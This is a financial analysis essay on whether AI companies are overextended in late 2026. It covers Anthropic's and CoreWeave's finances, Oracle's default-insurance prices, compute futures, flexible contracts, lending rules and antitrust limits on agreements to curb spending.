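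The tolerable-delay formula can show how late Anthropic's revenue could be when that larger bill begins. The table assumes that the bill stays the same each year and that Anthropic expects its revenue to grow steadily for one year from $81 billion. The last column also assumes that a fifth of revenue goes on salaries and other costs. The figures are illustrative because Anthropic has not published a forecast.

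| Planned growth in a year | Revenue when the larger bill begins | Tolerable delay, computing bill only | Tolerable delay with other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $122 billion | 1.6 months | None |
| Twofold | $162 billion | 5.9 months | 2.1 months |
| Threefold | $243 billion | 8.2 months | 5.7 months |

Faster growth helps here because revenue starts from a known level. The more it grows before the bill rises, the more room Anthropic has.

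These delays are short, but they don't account for Anthropic's cash, which Tully put at $122 billion. If revenue stayed at $81 billion and other costs still took a fifth, Anthropic would be about $6 billion short in the first year and $50 billion short in each later year. Its cash would last until about the start of 2030. If revenue instead fell by half immediately and stayed there, the cash would run out in about two years.

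Anthropic could therefore survive a long pause in its growth, which an overextended company could not. But it would be in trouble if many customers left, and most are free to do so. Its safety also owes a lot to having raised $65 billion in May 2026, before share prices fell in the autumn. Its planned share sale was still pending when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

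### CoreWeave and the patience of lenders

CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $110 million a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). Its revenue had grown 168 per cent in a year, but its interest expense equalled 23 per cent of revenue. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that the company raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion, about a third of its planned capital expenditure.

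The tolerable-delay formula gives two answers for CoreWeave, depending on which costs its revenue must cover. If it must cover total costs, the tolerable delay is negative, because third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion and total costs were about $4.37 billion. Even if revenue kept growing at its recent pace, CoreWeave would need two more months to cover its current costs, which are also growing.

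CoreWeave's lenders are in a better position than this suggests, because some of those costs, such as the falling value of its chips, don't require cash straight away. Suppose the company's income after running costs should be 1.4 times its loan payments, the ratio used in two of its loans, and that this income grows as fast as revenue has. The tolerable delay is then ln(1.4) / ln(2.68) years, or about four months. This is only a rough illustration, because the ratio applies to particular loans, not the whole company.

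CoreWeave has protection that a lab lacks, because its customers have promised to buy about $132.5 billion of computing, ten times its expected revenue for 2026. If they pay, CoreWeave does not need to find new customers for most of the capacity it is building. But this protection depends on the customers' finances, and one of them is OpenAI, which by September 2025 had agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of computing.

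CoreWeave is overextended in the plainest sense, since it needs both punctual customers and a steady supply of new money.

### Bonds and shares in the autumn

New funding became less certain in October. CoreWeave's bonds fell for two days, pushing their yield, the yearly return to someone who buys at the market price and holds to maturity, above 15 per cent. Its shares fell 15.5 per cent on 14 October, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". Some of the pressure came from outside the industry, as American inflation was higher than expected that day and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5.3 per cent.

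A higher yield makes new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave but does not change what it pays on bonds it has already sold. On $10 billion of new debt, for example, a rate of 15 per cent instead of 9 per cent would add $600 million a year in interest.

In November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets, so they usually charge more interest. CoreWeave can still borrow against its chips and contracts, but each such loan leaves fewer assets for other creditors to claim. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even as the company raised its forecast.

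Share prices fell across the industry. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. The index fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

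Oracle's troubles built up over a longer period. On 20 July the price of a credit default swap (CDS) on its debt reached 203 basis points, or 2.03 per cent a year, the highest since records began in 2008, according to 东方财富网's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026). The rating agency S&P then downgraded the company. By 25 September one of its bonds yielded more than 8 per cent, according to Nix's *Oracle-Aktie* (2026). Duprey's *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (2026) reported that CDS prices for both Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, were at record highs in late November. Oracle's CDS price reached 384.87 basis points on 4 December, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

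### What a CDS price means

At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $385,000 a year. This does not mean Oracle has a 3.85 per cent chance of defaulting each year.

The chance of default implied by the price of insurance depends on how much lenders would recover. If they recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would pay out the other 60. At a price of 3.85 per cent a year, it would break even on average if the yearly default rate were 3.85 / 0.6, or 6.4 per cent, which comes to about 27 per cent over five years. The same price implies a 21 per cent chance of default over five years if lenders recovered only 20 cents, and a 38 per cent chance if they recovered 60.

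All of these figures are probably too high, because sellers of protection charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect. Defaults tend to happen together in bad times, when losses are hardest to bear. If half the price were payment for taking that risk, the 27 per cent would fall to about 15. The price can also rise without anyone becoming more pessimistic, for example when a bank that has lent a lot for Oracle's data centres buys protection to reduce its exposure.

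Changes in the price of insuring debt against default are more informative. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt nearly doubled between July and December, so investors either thought default was more likely or wanted much more money to bear the risk. S&P still rated Oracle BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Only a few per cent of companies with that rating have defaulted within five years.

None of the companies in the table had defaulted by early December. Oracle still had an investment-grade rating, and CoreWeave had just raised its revenue forecast. Smaller developers are harder to follow, because a private credit fund can postpone a borrower's payments without disclosing it. The visible damage was to fund-raising, as OpenAI sought less money and several data-centre companies, including the Nvidia-backed Australian operator Firmus, delayed selling shares to the public.

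### Signs that demand is real

These falls happened while AI companies were still short of computing capacity. In September OpenAI described its supply as very inadequate, according to 金融界, even though its plans were among the largest in the industry. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in a single quarter, nearly 30 per cent of its revenue. In a glut, a company would not need to pay that much to get capacity quickly.

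Customers have also been paying early. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and expects about $9 billion of prepayments, according to Global Data Center Hub. These customers presumably expect to need the computing, and prepayment costs CoreWeave less than borrowing at 15 per cent would. But it leaves CoreWeave with less to collect later. If a customer pays $1 billion in advance for a year of computing, CoreWeave must still pay for power and interest during that year, with no more income from that customer.

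Revenue growth is the best evidence that people want what the labs sell. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses were each spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from 950 in September 2025. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to April 2026 was $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*

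Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence than Anthropic's because they show what companies are building, not what their customers are using. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* also warns that buyers may order twice during a shortage. For example, a cloud company that needs 10,000 chips might order 10,000 from each of two suppliers in case one is late. When the shortage ends, it cancels half of the 20,000, and the suppliers' sales fall even though the company needs as many chips as before.

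Rental prices would be a better guide, since they should fall as soon as capacity exceeds demand. But CoreWeave's renewed contract for H100 chips and Amazon's H100 price cut both date from 2025, so neither reflects prices after OpenAI's growth stalled.

One lab's revenue can also arrive late when overall demand for AI is strong. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, and some of the customers OpenAI expected may have gone to competitors. AIAIAI.FYI gives the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, as the main cause of the shortfall, and reports that OpenAI expects more revenue from advertising and cybersecurity. But a supplier that has built capacity for one lab benefits little from another's success unless it can switch that capacity to the other lab.

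### Did caution cost Anthropic sales?

Anthropic had bought too little computing for 2026, so it bought $5 billion more on short-term contracts. That spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Long-term contracts would probably have been cheaper. If they had supplied the same computing for 25% less, Anthropic would have saved $1.25 billion and made a third-quarter operating profit of about $680 million.

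It is harder to show that Anthropic lost customers. Its revenue grew by about 145 per cent between the first and second quarters but by only 47 per cent between the second and third. Nolan (2026) also describes this slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A shortage of computing could have caused it, but Mowshowitz gives other reasons, including the poor reception of some Claude models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and customers' concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data. Demand exceeded Anthropic's server capacity earlier in the year, so it may well have lost some sales then, but nobody has published an estimate.

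Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI suggests that a large supply of computing is not enough to win customers. OpenAI planned a bigger computing build-out, but by November Anthropic had more revenue. Two companies over a few months are not enough evidence to establish a rule, and both were short of computing.

Anthropic could be cautious partly because other companies took more risk. One of its larger suppliers is SpaceX, whose Colossus data centres were built by xAI to train its own models. Anthropic rents capacity there for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Anthropic can therefore get large amounts of computing without a long commitment, while SpaceX risks losing $15 billion a year in revenue at short notice. If every lab waited for someone else to build, there would be no spare capacity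 to rent.

### *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*

In May 2026, before that autumn's falls, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* by Qianan Wang and Zen Chen proposed several tests for whether each part of the AI industry was in a financial bubble. One compares a company's share price with the value of the profits it might plausibly earn. Another checks whether prices are growing explosively, with each rise tending to lead to a larger one. Others track excitement in news and social media, sales of new shares, and whether capex earns back its cost.

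Wang and Chen offer a method more than new results, and they describe their empirical design as illustrative. Their conclusion rests mainly on earlier research and published company figures. They call AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the clearest signs of a bubble in speculative data-centre projects, highly valued private labs and application companies with thin profits. They consider prices best supported at the large listed companies that supply infrastructure.

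In the autumn, credit stress was worst at CoreWeave and Oracle and much milder at the richest hyperscalers, which fits their view that risk varies across the industry. But chip companies, which they thought had some of the best support, lost a quarter of their value in two months. This shows that large current profits are little protection against a fall in share prices. It does not prove that chip shares had been in a bubble, because investors may have had good reasons to lower their forecasts. The explosive-price test cannot prove a bubble either, as Wang and Chen acknowledge, because explosive growth in profits can produce the same pattern.

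### Compared with railways and telecoms

Four differences between the AI build-out and the earlier booms affect how much harm late revenue could do.

| | Railways | Telecoms | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of finance | Mostly shares in Britain, many more bonds in America | Bonds and loans from suppliers | Profits at hyperscalers, shares at labs, debt at Oracle and neoclouds |
| Life of the assets | Decades | Decades for fibre, much less for equipment | About five years for chips, decades for buildings |
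| Use of existing capacity | Traffic grew, but receipts per mile fell | Most fibre was dark and prices were collapsing | Labs still reported shortages |
| Buyers | Millions of passengers and many shippers | Many households and businesses | A few labs and hyperscalers |

The AI build-out is more soundly financed than the telecoms boom was, at least at the richest hyperscalers. Their shareholders would bear most of the loss in a bust, much as British railway shareholders did. Oracle and CoreWeave look more like the heavily indebted American railways.

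High use of existing capacity is the strongest reason to doubt that the industry has already built too much, but it is weaker evidence that the capacity still under construction will be needed. On Britain's railways, receipts per mile fell only once the new lines began to open. Much of the capacity OpenAI has ordered from Oracle will open over the next few years.

If customers arrive late, owners of chips lose more than owners of railway track or fibre, because chips have much shorter lives. But if the industry stops buying chips, its surplus will be gone within a few years, whereas surplus track and fibre depressed prices for much longer.

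AI compares worst on customer concentration. Losing one passenger made almost no difference to a railway, but if Oracle's original contract with OpenAI still stands at $300 billion, OpenAI accounts for nearly half of Oracle's orders. Oracle could try to rent the same data centres to someone else, and would probably succeed while computing is scarce, but that would be much harder if the other labs' revenue were also late.

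## What could limit overextension

If OpenAI could cancel its orders from Oracle at any time, late revenue would be less dangerous for OpenAI but more dangerous for Oracle. Many ways of limiting overextension similarly protect one company by exposing another to more risk. Others reduce the total loss, but often by slowing construction, which has drawbacks of its own.

| Measure | Step in the argument it weakens | Who would have to act | Main cost | Position in late 2026 |
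|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible contracts | Fixed payments | Labs, cloud companies and their lenders | Higher prices or later delivery | In use, in many forms |
| Computing futures | Fixed payments | Exchanges, regulators and traders | Cash deposits, and gains given up if prices rise | Tiny markets, with the big exchanges awaiting approval |
| Disclosure rules | Little restraint from lenders | Regulators or legislators | Reporting work and lost secrecy | Proposed |
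| Limits on bank lending | Little restraint from lenders, and the spread of defaults | Bank regulators | Dearer credit | Recommended by the BIS and IMF |
| Agreement to spend less | Rivalry | AI companies, probably with government permission | Less computing at higher prices | None announced |

### Flexible contracts

A lab can order capacity in stages, committing to a second building only when the first is nearly full. It can buy an option to take more capacity later. It can also negotiate an exit clause, like the one that lets Anthropic leave its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Prepayment mainly protects the supplier, which gets paid before the customer can run into trouble.

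In a hypothetical case, a data centre costs its owner $100 million but would be worth only $40 million to anyone else in a slump. If demand is weak, the loss is $60 million. A lab that has promised to pay the full cost bears all of it. A lab that paid $20 million for an option can let it lapse, which leaves the owner to lose the other $40 million. Staged orders, unlike options, reduce the total loss. If the owner has built only half of the data centre when demand disappoints, the loss is $30 million. But if demand is strong, the second half arrives late, and the lab may lose customers in the meantime.

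Suppliers charge for carrying this risk. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), CoreWeave receives $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt on contracts of four or five years, and more than $40 million on shorter ones. At $22.5 million a year, a five-year contract costs $112.5 million per megawatt. If prices don't change, renting for short periods at $40 million a year is cheaper only for a lab that needs the capacity for less than about 2.8 years.

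One of CoreWeave's loans shows how such terms shift risk. In November 2026 the company was preparing to borrow about $4.5 billion against chips and a contract with Meta, at 7 to 7.5 per cent. CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds yielded 17.9 per cent that month, while Meta's new five-year bonds paid 5.85 per cent. Lenders were therefore pricing the loan almost as if Meta owed the money. But under the agreement CoreWeave has filed, Meta pays only for computing it receives, and it can reclaim its prepaid fees if events outside CoreWeave's control delay delivery for long enough. OpenAI can cancel an order after 30 days of such a delay.

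By the time a customer asks for a refund, CoreWeave may have spent much of the money on construction. Several of the loans let lenders hold on to the cash a project earns if there is a serious breach of the customer's contract. CoreWeave still has to pay rent on leases that run for 12 to 15 years. Meta's right to leave has become a risk for CoreWeave's shareholders and unsecured lenders, which helps explain why unsecured lenders want 10 percentage points more in interest than secured lenders.

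The terms of the new loan were not yet public in late November, and Meta may have agreed to guarantee it or to pay no matter what happens. That would return the risk to Meta, which can easily afford it. CoreWeave had disclosed no refunds or terminations, though in the third quarter it reclassified $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments because those customers' contracts had become cancellable.

A similar clause has already worried lenders. In September Oracle notified the developer of its Jupiter campus in New Mexico that it might defer payments if the site was not ready in 2028. Oracle said such notices do not alone mean that a project is late. But the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus were trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, so the lenders would lose nearly $2 billion if they sold at that price.

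### Futures and insurance

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. The buyer pays the seller the difference if the market price turns out lower, and receives it if the price turns out higher. CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, describes contracts in *The new currency for the AI economy* that each cover 730 hours on one Nvidia chip, about a month's use. They settle in cash against an index of rental prices.

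Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 H100 chips to rent out next December. It sells 10,000 contracts at $2.75 an hour.

| Rental price in December | Rent from customers | Gain or loss on futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 an hour | $12.4 million | $7.7 million gain | $20.1 million |
| $2.75 an hour | $20.1 million | None | $20.1 million |
| $4.00 an hour | $29.2 million | $9.1 million loss | $20.1 million |

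The neocloud now knows what it will earn, as long as it finds customers at the market price. A lab that has signed a take-or-pay contract could sell futures too. If demand for AI arrives late everywhere, rental prices should fall and the futures will pay. Prices may stay high if the lab's customers have instead gone to a rival, and the futures will then pay nothing. In that case, the lab could rent out its spare computing capacity at a good price, if its contract allows.

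An option on the rental price would work more like insurance. The neocloud might pay 15 cents an hour for a promise to make up any shortfall below $2, and would still benefit if prices rose. Broadcom's guarantee on the chips that Anthropic leases similarly protects their resale value. But an AI downturn could trigger claims while leaving Broadcom, or any other insurer whose business depends on AI, less able to pay them.

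Futures can also leave a company short of cash, because exchanges make traders cover their losses every day. If the neocloud had sold futures for a whole year and the price rose by $1, it would owe $87.6 million immediately, long before it collected the higher rents. The German company Metallgesellschaft lost more than $1 billion in 1993 after hedging long-term oil contracts with futures that required such payments.

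Very little of this trading existed in 2026. CME announced its futures in May, and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), another large exchange operator, followed within days, according to The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*. Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events, was already offering contracts on chip rental prices. Fortune (2026) reported that trading in these contracts had reached $4.4 million by 27 July, compared with $285,000 on its rival Polymarket. By comparison, more than $70 billion of oil futures are traded every day.

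CME hoped to start trading compute futures on 5 October but needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. In November the CFTC extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading was unlikely to begin before 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 金融界. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the long review when Kalshi offered a similar product.

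The CFTC had reasons to hesitate. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) explains that companies negotiate most prices privately, that a few suppliers may be able to influence them, and that prices vary by provider, region and contract. A cloud company that had sold futures might profit by cutting its advertised price just before the contracts settled. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that the variation in prices also makes hedges less reliable. If the index fell by 20 cents an hour while a neocloud's own rental prices fell by 60 cents, its futures would cover only a third of the loss.

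Even a mature market would be too small to hedge the bet Amodei described to Patel, which was $1 trillion a year for five years. He said "no hedge on earth" could save a company that bought that much and was wrong. If rental prices halved, the sellers of that protection would owe about $500 billion a year. Only a few large technology companies, banks and investment funds have anything like that much money, and many of them would be losing money on AI at the same time. CME also plans to list contracts only 36 months ahead, so they would not cover all of a five-year commitment.

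Futures could help a neocloud protect a few hundred million dollars of rent. The trader Don Wilson expects them to reduce the cost of capital (Kutler 2026). But a neocloud with a guaranteed price is a safer borrower, so lenders may let it borrow more, and it may end up with twice as many chips and as close to default as before.

### Disclosure and limits on lending

Lenders can restrain a borrower only if they know what it owes. The BIS argues that authorities "cannot respond to risks they cannot see", and wants more detailed reporting of private credit, of borrowing by investment funds and of their links with banks. These proposals would reveal who had lent to a data centre, but not necessarily circular financing. Regulators would also need reports from the AI companies to detect that, which is closer to what Warren and Blumenthal propose in their bill.

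The BIS also wants countries to finish adopting Basel III, the international standards for bank capital, and to apply comparable rules to other lenders. Funds that let investors withdraw would have to be better prepared for a rush of withdrawals. Investors who borrow against securities would face minimum "haircuts", which limit the loan to less than the securities are worth. With a 10 per cent haircut, an investor could borrow at most $90 against $100 of bonds.

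Vamvakidis and Wu recommend that regulators make banks hold more capital against lending to AI and private credit, and limit how much a bank can lend to these sectors. A hypothetical bank that lends $1 billion to data centres might have to fund $120 million of it with shareholders' money instead of $80 million. If shareholders expect a 12 per cent return and depositors 4 per cent, replacing $40 million of deposits with shareholders' money would cost the bank $3.2 million a year, or about 0.3 percentage points of interest on the loan. That is unlikely to stop a neocloud from borrowing if it already pays 6 percentage points above the benchmark rate. The main benefit is that the bank could lose another $40 million before its depositors were at risk.

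Limits on concentration could do more, depending on whether regulators treat borrowers with the same tenant as connected. Suppose a bank with $20 billion of capital may lend no more than $5 billion to any connected group of borrowers, and it lends $1 billion to each of ten data-centre companies. If OpenAI is the only tenant of all ten, the bank has in effect lent $10 billion, twice the limit, against one company's promise to pay. Its supervisor would see ten separate borrowers unless it also asked about their tenants.

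These rules are open to good objections. If regulation makes bank loans more expensive, borrowers may turn to lenders that regulators watch less closely. The IMF's proposal would partly prevent this by covering banks' loans to private credit funds, but those funds also get money from insurers and pension funds. Lending rules would hardly affect a hyperscaler that pays from its own profits. Public disclosure could show competitors what a company pays for computing, though confidential reports to a regulator would avoid that. Regulators may also misjudge which projects deserve money, as critics of Lord Dalhousie's railway board believed. The BIS accepts that its proposals for non-bank lenders involve trade-offs.

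Both institutions were still making recommendations in 2026. The BIS was also urging governments to resist calls to loosen existing bank rules, which suggests that tighter rules will not be easy to pass.

### An agreement to spend less

Rules on lending do not address the competition between firms. In the earlier example of five competing firms, each could expect $120 billion if all of them halved their spending, but a firm that broke the agreement could expect $189 billion. To deter this, the others would need a way to make that firm lose more than the extra $69 billion.

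Firms that agree to limit spending could threaten to resume full spending in the next contest if one of them cheats. The cheating firm would then earn $40 billion in that contest instead of $120 billion, and the $80 billion loss is enough to deter cheating if the next contest comes soon. The threat fails if firms believe the first contest will settle who dominates AI for good, so an agreement is hardest to sustain when the race is most intense.

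Such an agreement would also probably be illegal. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output much like one to fix prices. In 1889 the Trans-Missouri Freight Association, a group of western railways, agreed on common rates. The railways later argued in court that the rates were reasonable and prevented ruinous competition, a defence that an AI company might also use. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1897.

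The law has a sound economic purpose. In the earlier example with five rivals, where useful capacity expands the market, an agreement to act as a single company would raise their combined profit from $36 billion to $100 billion. But it would cut the net gain to society from $396 billion to $300 billion, because customers would get less computing and pay more for it. Restraint benefits society only to the extent that companies are spending to take business from one another, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate how much of their spending does that.

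Several AI executives had publicly supported slowing AI development for safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown". Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in "AI & Antitrust". Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

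An agreement to protect balance sheets would be harder to defend than one about safety, because it would first benefit the companies' own shareholders and lenders. A waiver for safety talks might not cover a promise to order fewer chips. But if companies slowed down together for safety reasons, they might also need less computing.

A company can limit its spending on its own, as Amodei says Anthropic does by buying only as much computing as it could afford in a 10th-percentile year. It then bears the whole cost of any customers it loses. A government could also impose one limit on every company, so they would not have to agree among themselves, but it would have to decide how much computing is enough.

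### The cost of building too little

Rental prices in 2026 suggest that a strict limit on construction could have done real harm. On Kalshi, the implied price of renting an H100 for an hour rose from about $1.70 in March to about $2.75 in August, according to Dune. The H100 dates from 2022, and an ageing chip would not normally become so much more expensive unless computing was scarce. Prices for two newer chips rose by nearly 80 per cent. The shortage may have begun to ease, since one index for the newer B200 fell 13 per cent in the four weeks to 17 August.

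When computing is scarce, some customers go without it even though they would have paid more than it costs to supply. A hospital might postpone a research project, or a small software company might drop a product. These losses are hard to see because they don't show up as defaults, but any limit meant to prevent a bust has to be weighed against them.

Limits on borrowing would also hurt some companies much more than others. Microsoft can pay for a data centre from its profits, but a neocloud usually has to borrow. If the neocloud can no longer expand, its customers may have to go to a hyperscaler. The BIS wants tighter financial rules, but it also wants competition policy to stop a few firms from capturing most of the gains from AI, and these aims can conflict. Futures on computing power might instead help smaller companies. The CFTC notes that the White House's 2025 AI plan called for better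 financial markets for computing power so that start-ups and academics could access it.

Requiring companies to borrow less does not have to reduce how much they build, if shareholders provide more of the money. A hypothetical neocloud buys $10 billion of chips that should earn $2.8 billion a year after running costs. If it borrows $8 billion at 9 per cent and repays over five years, it owes $2.06 billion a year and can still make its payments if that income falls by 27 per cent. If it buys the same chips with $5 billion borrowed on the same terms and $5 billion from shareholders, it owes $1.29 billion a year and can still make its payments if the income falls by 54 per cent.

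Financing projects with more shareholder money and less debt is safer but more expensive. If shareholders expect a return of 20 per cent, replacing $3 billion of debt with their money costs about $330 million a year more. Companies can also raise that money only while shareholders are willing to invest. In early 2026, when investors were eager to buy AI shares, lenders could have insisted on this at fairly low cost. By the autumn OpenAI was struggling to fill a funding round, and the same requirement might have stopped some projects.
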